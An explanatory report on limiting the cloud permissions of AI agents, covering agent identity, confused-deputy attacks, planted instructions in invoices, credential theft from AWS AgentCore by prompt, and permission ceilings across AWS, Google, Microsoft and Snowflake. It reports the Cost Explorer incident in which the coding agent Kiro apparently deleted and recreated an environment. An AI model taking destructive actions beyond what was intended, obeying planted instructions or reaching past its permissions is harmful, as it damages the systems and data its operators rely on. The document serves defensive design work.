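Splitting the work among several agents can also defeat the rule. AWS advises against letting any "single component" combine all three capabilities. Suppose one agent reads the invoices and writes a summary, a second looks up customer records, and a third sends email. Each has only one capability, but if the second and third follow any instructions in the text they receive, an instruction in an invoice can pass through all three. The company therefore has to apply the rule to any group of agents that act on one another's output. AWS expects such design patterns to reduce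 the risk substantially, which seems right for data theft, but it offers no measurements.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS had an incident involving an agent and an overly broad role. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to view and manage their AWS spending.

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon then wrote an internal postmortem.

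TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a newspaper's sources as saying that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but worked without the approval that human work would usually need. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and described this and another recent outage involving AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

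In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

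A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. The spokesperson said the engineer in this case was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

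Amazon also called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". GeekWire notes that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident but said it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The disagreement may therefore be more about where in the company the second incident happened than about whether it happened.

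Neither Amazon nor the newspaper disputes that the December event interrupted Cost Explorer in one region, in mainland China, while engineers were using an AI tool with an overly permissive role. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but gives no length to compare with the reported 13 hours, and it doesn't mention the reported deletion. Both accounts have weaknesses, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

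### Whether permissions and autonomy are alternatives

If the newspaper's account of the deletion is right, access control and AI autonomy both contributed, although Amazon's spokesperson called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The deletion required both the role's excess permission and Kiro's decision to delete the environment. A role without that permission would have stopped Kiro. If Kiro had needed a person's approval for that step, the person might have refused.

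If an engineer read and approved the plan, Amazon is right that autonomy had little to do with the incident. The senior employee's account suggests otherwise, and Amazon has described Kiro's default behaviour without saying whether Kiro asked for approval on that occasion.

Amazon's better argument is that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. This is true, but it doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to make it, and AWS's own advice suggests a person would have been less likely. In a post AWS published on 14 April 2026, less than two months after the rebuttal, Goodman warns that engineers' roles rely on human judgement that an agent lacks. Microsoft similarly says it blocks agents from many powerful Entra roles because those roles assume a careful human administrator. A role can be reasonable for an engineer but too broad for the engineer's agent, so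 whether it is "misconfigured" depends on who or what will use it.

Amazon's position is stronger as advice on what to fix. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to predict what Kiro would do. Autonomy mainly affects how likely an agent is to use a dangerous permission and how soon anyone can step in.

The dispute returned in March 2026 over failures in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), republished from the Financial Times, quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and AI had not caused it. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's error "have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026).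 Even on Amazon's account, the error and the size of the damage had separate causes, so the company could reduce the damage without settling who or what had made the error.

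## Whose identity and authority an agent acts under

An agent makes every cloud request under some principal, which determines which permissions the cloud checks and whose name appears in its logs. In Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer interruption, Kiro worked through a role that an engineer was using.

### Three ways to run the same agent

An agent can use a person's login, so that its requests look the same to the cloud as that person's own. It can act only as itself, with its own credentials and role. Or it can carry both identities, so that each request shows both the agent and the person it is working for, and succeeds only if both have the necessary permission. This last arrangement is a strict form of delegated access, the general term for an agent acting with authority passed to it by a particular user.

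Suppose the shop's engineer has all 36 permissions in the account, and the agent's role has only the 4 that the repair needs. The agent opens a supplier's invoice in the billing folder and obeys an instruction planted in the invoice to delete a backup. If the agent is using the engineer's login, the cloud deletes the backup. If it acts as itself, the cloud denies the request because the agent's role has no permission to delete anything. If it carries both identities, the cloud also denies the request, because the engineer has the permission but the agent doesn't.

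In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, bases an agent's identity on whether it serves the whole company or a single person. An agent that sorts support tickets handles them for every customer, so Thakker would run it under its own identity. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for an engineer, so he would have it carry the engineer's identity alongside its own. He would let that agent propose changes but put each one through the same review as a person's change.

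By that test, the agent repairing the cost reporter should carry both identities, because the engineer asked for the repair. An agent that ran every night and fixed whatever it found would serve the company as a whole, so it would have no user's identity to carry.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the Five Eyes agencies' version, reported by TechInformed, a person with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. Investigators may take longer to notice the misuse because, in the log, a trusted agent is using permissions it has.

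Suppose a marketing trainee at the shop can only read the cost reporter's logs and the billing folder. The trainee asks the agent to point the reporter at a different folder. If the agent acted under its own identity, it would make the change, because the cloud checks only the agent's role. The request would fail if the agent used the trainee's login or carried both identities.

The table compares the trainee's request with two planted instructions that the agent meets while working for the engineer.

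| Arrangement | Invoice: delete a backup | Trainee: change the settings | Invoice: change the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's login | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Agent as itself | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both identities | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

An agent that uses its user's login has only that user's permissions, so a trainee can't use it to exceed their own. But if an engineer's agent follows instructions planted in an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice could do anything the engineer can. Giving the agent its own narrow role limits what the invoice's author could do, but a trainee could then use the agent to do things their own permissions don't allow.

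None of the arrangements stops the agent from following the invoice's instruction to change the settings. The engineer and the agent both have permission to make that change, and the cloud doesn't check the supplier's identity. The request doesn't show that the instruction came from an invoice, so the cloud has no basis for refusing it.

NIST also treats identity as only part of the answer. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST believes stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Policy separation means keeping what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. Deterministic decisions follow fixed rules, so persuasive text in an invoice cannot change them.

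Some companies put a proxy between the agent and the cloud to attach credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees them. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but Thakker warns that a proxy that attaches them to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy has to identify which agent is calling and send requests only to approved destinations.

### AWS's four identity layers

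AWS's best-practice page on least privilege divides an agent's identity into four layers and assigns limits to three of them.

| Layer | What it identifies | Limits AWS puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The particular agent, as an entry in a directory | None listed |
| Service identity | The IAM role the agent runs under when it calls AWS | Broad limits on what the agent can ever do |
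| Transaction identity | A single call to the agent, through temporary credentials with their own policy and tags | Limits for one operation |
| User identity | The person the agent is acting for, through statements in a token | Limits that depend on the user |

For the cost reporter, the service identity would be a role with the 4 permissions. While the agent looked for the fault, the policy on its temporary credentials could limit it to the 3 read-only ones. The user identity would show that the engineer, not the trainee, made the request.

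IAM enforces the role and the policy on the temporary credentials, but the resource has to enforce the user's limits by examining the token. AgentCore Gateway, the AWS service that connects agents to their tools, runs under a single role that covers everything those tools need. AWS passes the user's details through the gateway so that the services behind it can apply that user's permissions. If a service ignores those details, a request the user isn't permitted to make succeeds because the gateway's role allows it. A customer who wants both the agent's and the user's identities checked therefore has to confirm that each service behind the gateway does so.

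### Google's certificates

Google bases its agent identities on SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Google Cloud builds each agent's name from a trust domain (normally the customer's organisation), the path of the agent's resource and the agent's ID. Nobody can edit the name, and it lasts as long as the agent does. An administrator can create the identity before anyone deploys the agent's code, so the right permissions can be in place when the agent starts.

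Google also gives the agent an X.509 certificate, a signed file that ties the agent's name to a cryptographic key. Google binds the agent's access tokens to this certificate, and the agent must prove it holds the matching key when it connects, so a stolen token normally fails elsewhere. Customers can switch this protection off to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, because the token contains no proof of who should hold it. Google's certificate supplies that proof for the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent is acting for the engineer or the trainee.

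### Microsoft's agent identities and sponsors

Microsoft separates an agent's permissions from its credentials. According to Microsoft's *Agent identities*, an agent identity in Entra has no credentials of its own and relies on its blueprint, or template, to obtain tokens. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, describes the steps when an agent acts alone:

1. Foundry presents the blueprint's credential to Entra.
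2. Entra returns a token for one particular agent identity.
3. Foundry exchanges it for another token that works only with the service the agent wants to call, such as Azure Storage.
4. That service checks the agent identity's roles and accepts or refuses the request.

When an agent acts for a signed-in user, Entra issues a token with the user as its subject and the agent as its "actor". The agent can then reach only what the user may access and has consented to share. When the agent acts without a user, its access depends only on its own permissions. Microsoft's *How to plan agent identity architecture* describes that access as broad and covering the whole tenant (one organisation's directory). An agent with its own identity can therefore have more access than any one of its users. Microsoft's best practices for Entra Agent ID advise against giving an agent its own permissions if a user's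 delegated permissions would be enough.

Microsoft also requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose, and advises adding an owner to administer the agent. Sponsors should confirm every 6 to 12 months that the agent is still needed. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports about 460 tests of who could change what, which found that sponsors had no technical control beyond adding other sponsors. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a sponsor can repair a misconfigured agent.

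In Foundry, agents still in development don't have separate identities. All the unpublished agents in a project share one, which saves developers from setting up permissions for each experiment but gives every agent the permissions that any other agent in the project needed. Microsoft tells customers to treat the shared identity as having a broader blast radius and to publish an agent that needs tighter control. A published agent gets its own identity, and an administrator has to assign its roles again.

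### How far a compromised blueprint reaches

The first part of Datadog Security Labs' analysis, published in June 2026, compares blueprints with Entra's older system for applications. An ordinary application has one identity in each tenant that uses it, while a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant. A blueprint used by three organisations could therefore link 750 agent identities, and anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint would have access to all of them. Each agent identity can also have a user account. The exposure grows as the organisations create more agents and give them more permissions.

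Some of those permissions are easy to miss. Microsoft's *Agent blueprint* explains that permissions granted to a blueprint through OAuth, a standard for delegating access, pass to every identity created from it. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity, so a reviewer must also check the blueprint. Microsoft bars agents from some powerful roles and permissions, but Datadog and Compass both found that dangerous ones remained available.

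The risk is greatest when another company publishes the blueprint, because that company holds the credential and its customers cannot see or replace it. Datadog compares this to granting the agent's permissions to the other company.

In a July 2026 follow-up post, Datadog Security Labs recommends restricting the roles that can add credentials to a blueprint, removing agents' unnecessary permissions, and alerting the security team whenever a blueprint gains a credential. It also advises customers to replace secrets (password-like strings that easily end up in code) with certificates or Azure-managed credentials, and to recreate an outside company's blueprint in their own tenant if they can.

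Microsoft's guidance agrees with much of this. It acknowledges that a compromised blueprint can affect every identity under it, and it limits secrets to development and testing. Its main remedy is one blueprint per "trust boundary", a group of agents that share so much, including secrets, files and network, that a compromise of one would probably spread to the rest anyway. If the online shop used Entra, the agent that reads suppliers' invoices and an agent that restores databases would have separate blueprints, provided they ran in separate environments.

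Datadog has a commercial interest here because it sells monitoring that detects suspicious changes to blueprints, but Microsoft concedes Datadog's central claim and Compass reproduced it. Datadog and Microsoft differ mostly in emphasis. Microsoft stresses that the link between a blueprint and its agents lets an administrator disable all of them at once, which helps the customer only if somebody notices the compromise.

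The roles for administering agents can also be a weak point. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes a flaw that let holders of the Agent ID Administrator role take over the identities of programs that weren't agents. The security company Silverfort found the flaw and reported it on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it by 9 April.

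### Whether an agent should inherit its user's rights

Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies want each agent to have its own identity. The agencies tell developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates. Microsoft advises against running an agent on an ordinary user account, partly because an agent can't complete a sign-in check designed for a person, and partly because its traffic makes it harder for Microsoft's software to recognise suspicious behaviour by either people or agents. NIST objects to agents that run on a laptop under the developer's account, because they can impersonate the developer and use all of that person's access.

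AWS is more accommodating. In his post on MCP access, Goodman accepts that coding assistants on developers' machines use the developers' credentials, but he would narrow what those credentials allow. For limiting permissions alone, this can work as well as giving the agent a separate identity. If the shop's engineer gave the agent temporary credentials cut from 36 permissions to 4, the cloud would block it from deleting a backup, just as it would block an agent with its own role.

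An agent with a shell on the engineer's laptop might find the engineer's full credentials and use those instead of the narrowed ones. NIST notes that local agents encourage people to store long-lasting credentials in files, and Thakker warns that a token for renewing access, kept beside a short-lived one, is itself a long-lived secret. Narrowing therefore protects the account only if the agent can't read the original credentials, for example because it runs in a sandbox. Narrowing also leaves the engineer's name on the agent's actions unless something marks the requests as agent-made.

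Thakker rules out letting an agent use a person's login, because the agent inherits everything the person can reach and nobody can tell the agent's actions from the person's. He also describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He names no company and doesn't say whether the agents had their own identities, so the case illustrates the risk of broad access better than it supports any particular identity arrangement.

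Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data company Immuta, rejects full inheritance for a different reason. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that agents should be "lower-trust identities" even when they work for a trusted employee, because an agent may complete a task in a way nobody anticipated when granting the employee's access.

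Scott's argument exposes a gap in the rule that both identities must have a permission. If the shop gave the agent all 36 permissions to avoid errors, checking them against the engineer's 36 would remove none. The rule still stops a user with few permissions, such as the trainee, from using the agent's broader ones. But when the user has access as broad as the engineer's, the rule limits the agent only if the agent's own role is narrower. A company that adopts the rule still has to decide what the agent needs, which is hard for open-ended tasks.

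The case for letting an agent inherit its user's access is mainly convenience. Convenience matters for security because users may be tempted to lend a login to an agent that keeps failing for lack of access. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing credentials until the secure path is also the easy one, and a busy engineer on call at night may do the same. For production systems, it seems better to give the agent a narrow role that the engineer can use without extra work, and to check the engineer's own rights as well.

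### Agents that hand work to other agents

Scott says that when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, the recipient should get only the access that part requires, and only for that task. If the agent repairing the cost reporter asks another agent to search the reporter's logs, it should pass on only one of its four permissions.

Separate roles alone don't achieve this. Suppose the repairing agent asks a database-restoring agent to delete an old backup, and the restoring agent has permission to do so. If the cloud checks only the restoring agent's role, the deletion succeeds, even though the repairing agent could not have done it itself. The restoring agent has become a confused deputy, with the repairing agent in the trainee's place. To prevent this, the cloud would have to check that the engineer and both agents all had permission before deleting the backup.

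That requires information about everyone involved to travel with the request. Forwarding the engineer's token would do this, but Thakker warns that someone could then steal the token at any step. Microsoft's token exchange is safer in this respect because each new token works with only one service. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows as they pass it on.

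TechInformed reports that the Five Eyes agencies want agents to authenticate one another through mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. They also want operators to keep a trusted registry of agents. These measures stop an outsider from posing as one of the company's agents, but they don't prevent a genuine agent from passing on an instruction it found in an invoice. Scott is sceptical of vendors who suggest that managing an agent's identity is enough to secure what it does.

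### What the logs can attribute

If the agent changes the cost reporter's settings with the engineer's login, the log shows only the engineer. If it acts as itself, the log shows only the agent, and nobody can tell from that entry whether the engineer or the trainee asked for the change. If it acts under both identities, the log can show both. Google Cloud's logs show both for agents with their own identities, if the customer has enabled logging.

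Microsoft's best practices describe what Entra's sign-in log records each time an agent obtains a token, including the resource, the type of credential and the outcome, but they don't list the fields a log must contain for attribution. In these logs, Datadog identifies "agent.agentType" as useful for distinguishing a blueprint's sign-in from other kinds, and "clientCredentialType" for showing whether the sign-in used a secret. A sign-in entry shows that the agent obtained a token for a service but not what it did there, so an investigator also needs the service's own log.

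Shared identities make it harder to tell which agent acted. Foundry's unpublished agents all appear under their project's identity, and Thakker notes that agents sharing one credential behind a proxy all look the same. More information is lost in longer delegation chains, and Scott describes an investigator who can see that a service account read sensitive data, but not who authorised it or why. For coding agents, Thakker recommends logging every command with the agent's identity and the task that triggered it.

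A log can name both the engineer and the agent and still be misleading, because the agent may have changed the settings after following malicious instructions in an invoice, without the engineer ever asking for the change. Investigators can start from the names, but they would also need a record of what the agent had read. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has proposed to address this by tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from.

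### NIST's agent identity project

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out the NCCoE's proposal in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle delegated authority, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. They planned to build on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, and to start with agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

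The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

The responses helped shape ten principles that NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should leave a record that it cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

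These principles are closer to Microsoft's and Thakker's position than to the use of borrowed logins, but they are a starting point for design and not yet instructions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to demonstrate them in working systems and then publish a practice guide with example designs built from commercial products. NCCoE is still soliciting comments and reviews them on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. SI stands for "super intelligence", which is now the US government's term for AI.

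## Upper limits on permissions that an agent cannot raise

An agent with its own identity can have its own narrow role, but somebody can later widen that role. A permission ceiling set outside the role still limits the agent's effective permissions, which are those left after the cloud applies every relevant policy.

A ceiling doesn't grant any permissions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley Rodriguez, whose ceiling allows every action in three services, for storage, monitoring and servers. Her only grant lets her create users in IAM, which isn't one of the three. She can therefore do nothing, because the ceiling blocks that action and doesn't give her access to the three services. Unlike an additional grant, an additional ceiling can't expand what a user is allowed to do.

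### Why a narrow role may not be enough

AWS's best-practice page recommends a permissions ceiling for every agent role because the ceiling still holds if someone changes the role's policies. In the cost reporter's account, a ceiling that excludes the access settings would stop an agent from using them to expand its own permissions.

People widen roles too. Sonrai Security's *AI in AWS* describes a hypothetical team that builds an agent to answer staff questions about company policy. Weeks later, another team reuses the agent to automate infrastructure and gives it permission to change the network. The agent can still read sensitive personnel files, and nobody notices that it now has both kinds of access. If the agent had a ceiling designed for its original job, the second team would have had to ask whoever controlled the ceiling to raise it before the new permission could take effect.

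A role can also be too broad from the start. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could steal an agent's temporary credentials from AgentCore with a single prompt. The default role was so broad that a thief could use the credentials to find other agents in the same account and region, download their source code and read their conversations. Zenity told AWS in December 2025. AWS blocked this method of stealing credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. A customer who had set a strict upper limit on that role's permissions could have limited the damage in the meantime.

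The ceiling can also contain mistakes. But an unwanted permission takes effect only if both the role and the ceiling allow it, so a single mistake usually won't grant one.

### AWS's four kinds of limit

AWS has four kinds of policy that can limit an agent's permissions without granting any.

| Limit | Who sets it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | Usually a security team | One role or user |
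| Session policy | The program that requests temporary credentials | One session, meaning one period of using a role |
| Service control policy (SCP) | Central administrators | Every user and role in the accounts it covers |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | Central administrators | Resources in the accounts it covers, whoever makes the request |

Permissions boundaries suit ready-made coding assistants. In the AWS post on MCP access, Goodman explains that a developer chooses such an assistant's role in a settings file but cannot change how the assistant behaves as it runs, so the limits must be set beforehand. He recommends creating separate roles for agents and having the security team attach a boundary to each. A boundary on the developer's own role would limit an agent using that role, but it would limit the developer just as much. For some requests, conditions that detect MCP traffic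 can restrict the agent without restricting the developer.

Session policies suit companies that write their own agents, because these companies can give an agent one role and narrow it for each tool. When the agent calls a tool, its code assumes the role and attaches a policy that allows only the permissions that tool needs. Goodman's sample code attaches AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy, so the agent can only read, even if its role lets it delete.

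However, the session policy is optional, and without one the session gets whatever the role and its other limits allow. The policy therefore restrains the agent only if fixed program code requests the credentials. An agent with a shell might be able to take on the same role again without the policy, so Goodman treats the role as the upper limit for agents with a shell and uses session policies to narrow their permissions further.

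SCPs work on a larger scale, applying to an AWS organisation, a group of accounts that a company manages together. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they limit all users and roles in the member accounts, including the root user, but nobody in the management account that runs the organisation. The online shop has only one account, so to limit its agent with an SCP, it would have to make that account a member of an organisation and manage the organisation from another account.

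RCPs also protect resources from outsiders. Suppose someone mistakenly edits the policy on one of the shop's backups so that another company's account can read it. An SCP would not stop the other company, because it limits only the shop's own users and roles. An RCP could block that access, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*. However, RCPs cover only some services. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, from the security vendor Native, counted 44 entries on AWS's list of supported services in August 2026, up from five at launch in November 2024. A company should check that the list includes the services holding its databases and backups.

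Neither SCPs nor RCPs restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf.

### The calculation for the cost reporter

Within one account, grants from the agent's role and from policies on resources add up, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. The limits then intersect, so a permission survives only if every limit allows it and no policy explicitly denies it. In the ordinary case:

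effective permissions = (grants ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCPs ∩ RCPs) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in both sets.

Suppose the shop has put its production account into an organisation, and a hurried administrator has given the agent's role all 36 permissions. The company has also set the following limits:

- The SCP stops every role except the backup program's and the administrators' from changing or deleting the four backups and the access settings. That removes 10 permissions and allows the other 26.
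- The RCP refuses requests from outside the company, so it allows this agent all 36.
- The boundary, which the company uses for all its maintenance agents, allows them to read and change the cost reporter, its logs and the billing folder, and to read the four databases. That makes 10 permissions.
- The session policy for diagnosing faults allows the agent to read all twelve resources, which makes 12.
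- A policy on each database explicitly denies this agent's role permission to read it, which removes 4.

| Policy applied | Permissions left |
|---|---|
| Role's grants | 36 |
| SCP | 26 |
| RCP | 26 |
| Boundary | 10 |
| Session policy | 7 |
| Explicit denials | 3 |

The agent can read the reporter, its logs and the billing folder, which is exactly what it needs to find the fault. To make the repair, its code requests new credentials with a session policy that lists only the 4 permissions needed. All 4 are within the other limits, so the agent gets them. The administrator's mistake affects neither task.

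If the code omitted the session policy, the agent would have 6 permissions. The two extra ones would let it change the billing folder and the logs, so it could overwrite the record of its own mistakes.

### Grants that bypass a boundary

The formula has exceptions, and they depend on how a resource's policy identifies the agent. When an agent takes on a role, AWS treats the session as the principal making the request. AWS (2025) explains what follows when a policy on a resource in the same account grants the agent access:

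- If the policy names the role, the boundary and the session policy still limit the grant.
- If it names the session, they limit the grant only where they explicitly deny the action. Leaving the action out is not enough.
- If it allows everyone and then uses a condition to single out the role, the boundary and session policy again fail to limit the grant by leaving the action out.

The last case is easy to miss, because a reader could take the policy for an ordinary grant to the role.

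Suppose an engineer at the shop is testing a restore and edits the policy on one backup so that the agent's session can read it. The boundary doesn't mention backups, so it doesn't block the request, and the SCP forbids only changing and deleting them. The agent's permissions during diagnosis rise from 3 to 4, and it can now copy the records of 50,000 customers. If the engineer had named the role instead of the session, the total would have stayed at 3. If the shop used a fixed session name, as Goodman's sample code does, the grant would keep working in later sessions.

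A more exact formula separates the two kinds of grant:

effective permissions = (((grants to the role ∩ boundary ∩ session policy) ∪ grants to the session) ∩ SCPs ∩ RCPs) − explicit denials

The symbol ∪ means combining two sets. "Grants to the session" also includes grants to everyone that a condition then narrows to the role.

In an AWS example, the boundary for an employee called Nikhil leaves out the service that stores secrets, but he can still read a secret if the secret's own policy lets him. He can't write to a certain log bucket, even if the bucket's policy lets him, because his boundary explicitly denies all access to it. A security team should therefore explicitly deny whatever an agent must never do. A resource's policy can't get around an omission in an SCP or RCP this way, because AWS requires both to allow a request before it considers the resource's policy.

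### Keeping the agent from changing its own limit

A boundary is a setting in the account, so a principal with enough control over access settings can remove it. In another AWS example, an administrator's policies let a colleague create users only with a boundary attached, and stop him from editing the boundaries or removing one from any user. An agent that creates roles for other programs needs similar restrictions.

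Zhang cannot use the storage service himself, but he can create a user who can. AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting him with storage. The agent repairing the cost reporter could likewise go beyond its own boundary by rewriting the reporter to read customer records, because the reporter runs under a different role. An SCP would limit both roles, but the shop can't use one to stop every program from reading its customer databases, since its website has to read them. The shop would have to give the reporter its own boundary.

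Agents that share a role also share its boundary, but AWS has started to offer a way to tell them apart. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS IAM for Agents, announced at the company's re:Invent conference, will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview that lets customers use such identities in access policies, even for agents under the same role.

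### Google's deny policies and access boundaries

Google Cloud grants roles through allow policies and restricts what those roles can do through two other kinds of policy. A deny policy blocks particular permissions, and a principal access boundary limits the resources a principal can reach. An AWS boundary can limit both actions and resources, but a Google customer may need both kinds of policy to do the same.

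Suppose the shop ran on Google Cloud and kept its backups in a separate project. A principal access boundary covering only the production project would stop the agent from reaching the backups, whatever its role. The boundary would not stop the agent from deleting a database in production, but a deny policy on deletion would.

In its guidance on prompt injection, Google Cloud recommends access boundaries for the broader purpose of confining coding agents to resources in the company's own organisation. With this boundary in place, an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in an invoice couldn't use its Google Cloud access to store customer records in an attacker's organisation. But all the shop's own resources would still be within the boundary.

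Google warns that if an agent uses a person's authority, a boundary on that person's identity also limits the person. This may matter little if the boundary covers the whole organisation, because engineers may seldom need anything outside it. A tighter boundary could be harmful. For example, if the shop blocked the engineer's identity from the backup project to protect the backups from the agent, the engineer couldn't restore a database in an emergency. Giving the agent its own identity avoids this problem.

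When Google Cloud announced support for agent identities at its Next '26 conference, allow and deny policies for them were generally available, but principal access boundaries were still in preview. Google also said a "Unified Access Policy" was coming soon, with rules on which tools and resources an agent may use and an option to require human approval.

### What Microsoft refuses to agents

Microsoft sets some of the upper limits itself. According to its documentation on authorisation for agents, Entra blocks agents from holding many powerful roles over a company's directory of users, groups and programs, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Customers also can't get around this by giving an agent a custom Entra role or adding it to a group that can hold Entra roles.

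Entra places similar limits on the permissions an agent can have in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach the directory and Microsoft 365. An administrator can't grant an agent User.ReadWrite.All, which gives full control of every user account, but can grant it User.Read.All, which only lets it read every profile.

Microsoft's list of roles still open to agents has more than 80 entries, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator. Microsoft describes the listed roles as "lower privileged", but an agent with one of these three could seriously damage a company's email, files or backups. Datadog and Compass also found that dangerous permissions remained available. Microsoft says the list will change, so customers need to recheck it.

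These bans protect the directory more than production systems. Separate Azure roles control access to servers, databases and other cloud resources, and Microsoft's documentation doesn't list any that agents cannot hold. Microsoft advises assigning an Azure role only for the resource the agent needs, such as Key Vault Reader on a single vault of secrets, but this doesn't prevent someone from granting the agent a broader role later. If the shop ran on Azure and someone made the agent a Contributor on the whole subscription, Entra's bans would not protect the customer databases.

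Azure checks deny assignments before roles, so they could serve as an upper limit on an agent's permissions, but as of 2025 customers could not create them directly. Azure created them for particular purposes, such as protecting a set of resources that a customer had deployed together. Customers therefore had less freedom to write a denial for one agent than on AWS or Google Cloud, which made it more important to keep each Azure role narrow.

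### A ceiling that applies only while an agent is active

Snowflake, a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, released Restricted Session Scopes in October 2026. Agents on the platform often log in as a user and inherit that user's roles. Snowflake says a scope narrows the user's rights whenever it detects that an agent is active, without changing the user's roles. A scope can never add rights.

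An administrator can set a scope for the whole account or for one user. In CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, users can also restrict their own sessions, but only within the administrator's limit. Snowflake's example lets agents read data anywhere but write only to a sandbox database. It also blocks administrative roles and a role that reveals personal data the platform normally masks.

If the shop kept its four customer databases on Snowflake, the engineer would have 12 permissions over them. The built-in read-only scope would limit the agent to 4 of these while the engineer kept all 12, which avoids the side effect Google warns about. But the agent could still read the records of all 200,000 customers, so the shop would also need to restrict which databases the agent can read.

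The scope takes effect only if Snowflake recognises the agent. It recognises its own agents, MCP connections, and outside agents that declare themselves or use an account type meant for agents. An outside agent that used an engineer's password and didn't declare itself would presumably keep all the engineer's rights. The scope therefore works best for companies that already stop staff from lending their logins to agents.

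### Who decides, and what remains possible

The ceilings differ in who controls them, what they leave open and whom else they restrict.

| Ceiling | Who decides | What the agent may still do | Who else it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra's bans | Microsoft | Use any permitted role it receives, and any Azure role | Nobody |
| AWS SCP | Central administrators | Use any granted permission the SCP allows | Everyone it covers |
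| AWS permissions boundary | Usually the security team | Use any granted permission within it, plus some direct grants | Anyone using the same role |
| Google principal access boundary | Administrators | Use any granted permission on the resources it includes | Anyone using the same identity |
| Restricted Session Scope | Administrators, with further limits by users | Use any of the user's rights within the scope | Nobody outside agent sessions |

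A limit set by the provider works even for customers who have never thought about agents. But the provider can only ban actions that would be wrong for nearly all customers, because it doesn't know, for example, which database holds a company's unpaid orders. AWS is also testing this approach with a limited number of customers. It manages their SCPs, including one they cannot change that prevents them from closing the account, among other things.

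Snowflake is right to let users tighten the administrator's limit but not loosen it. Users know the most about the task, but a central security team knows more about the company's data, and users may be tired, in a hurry, or trying to clear an error message.

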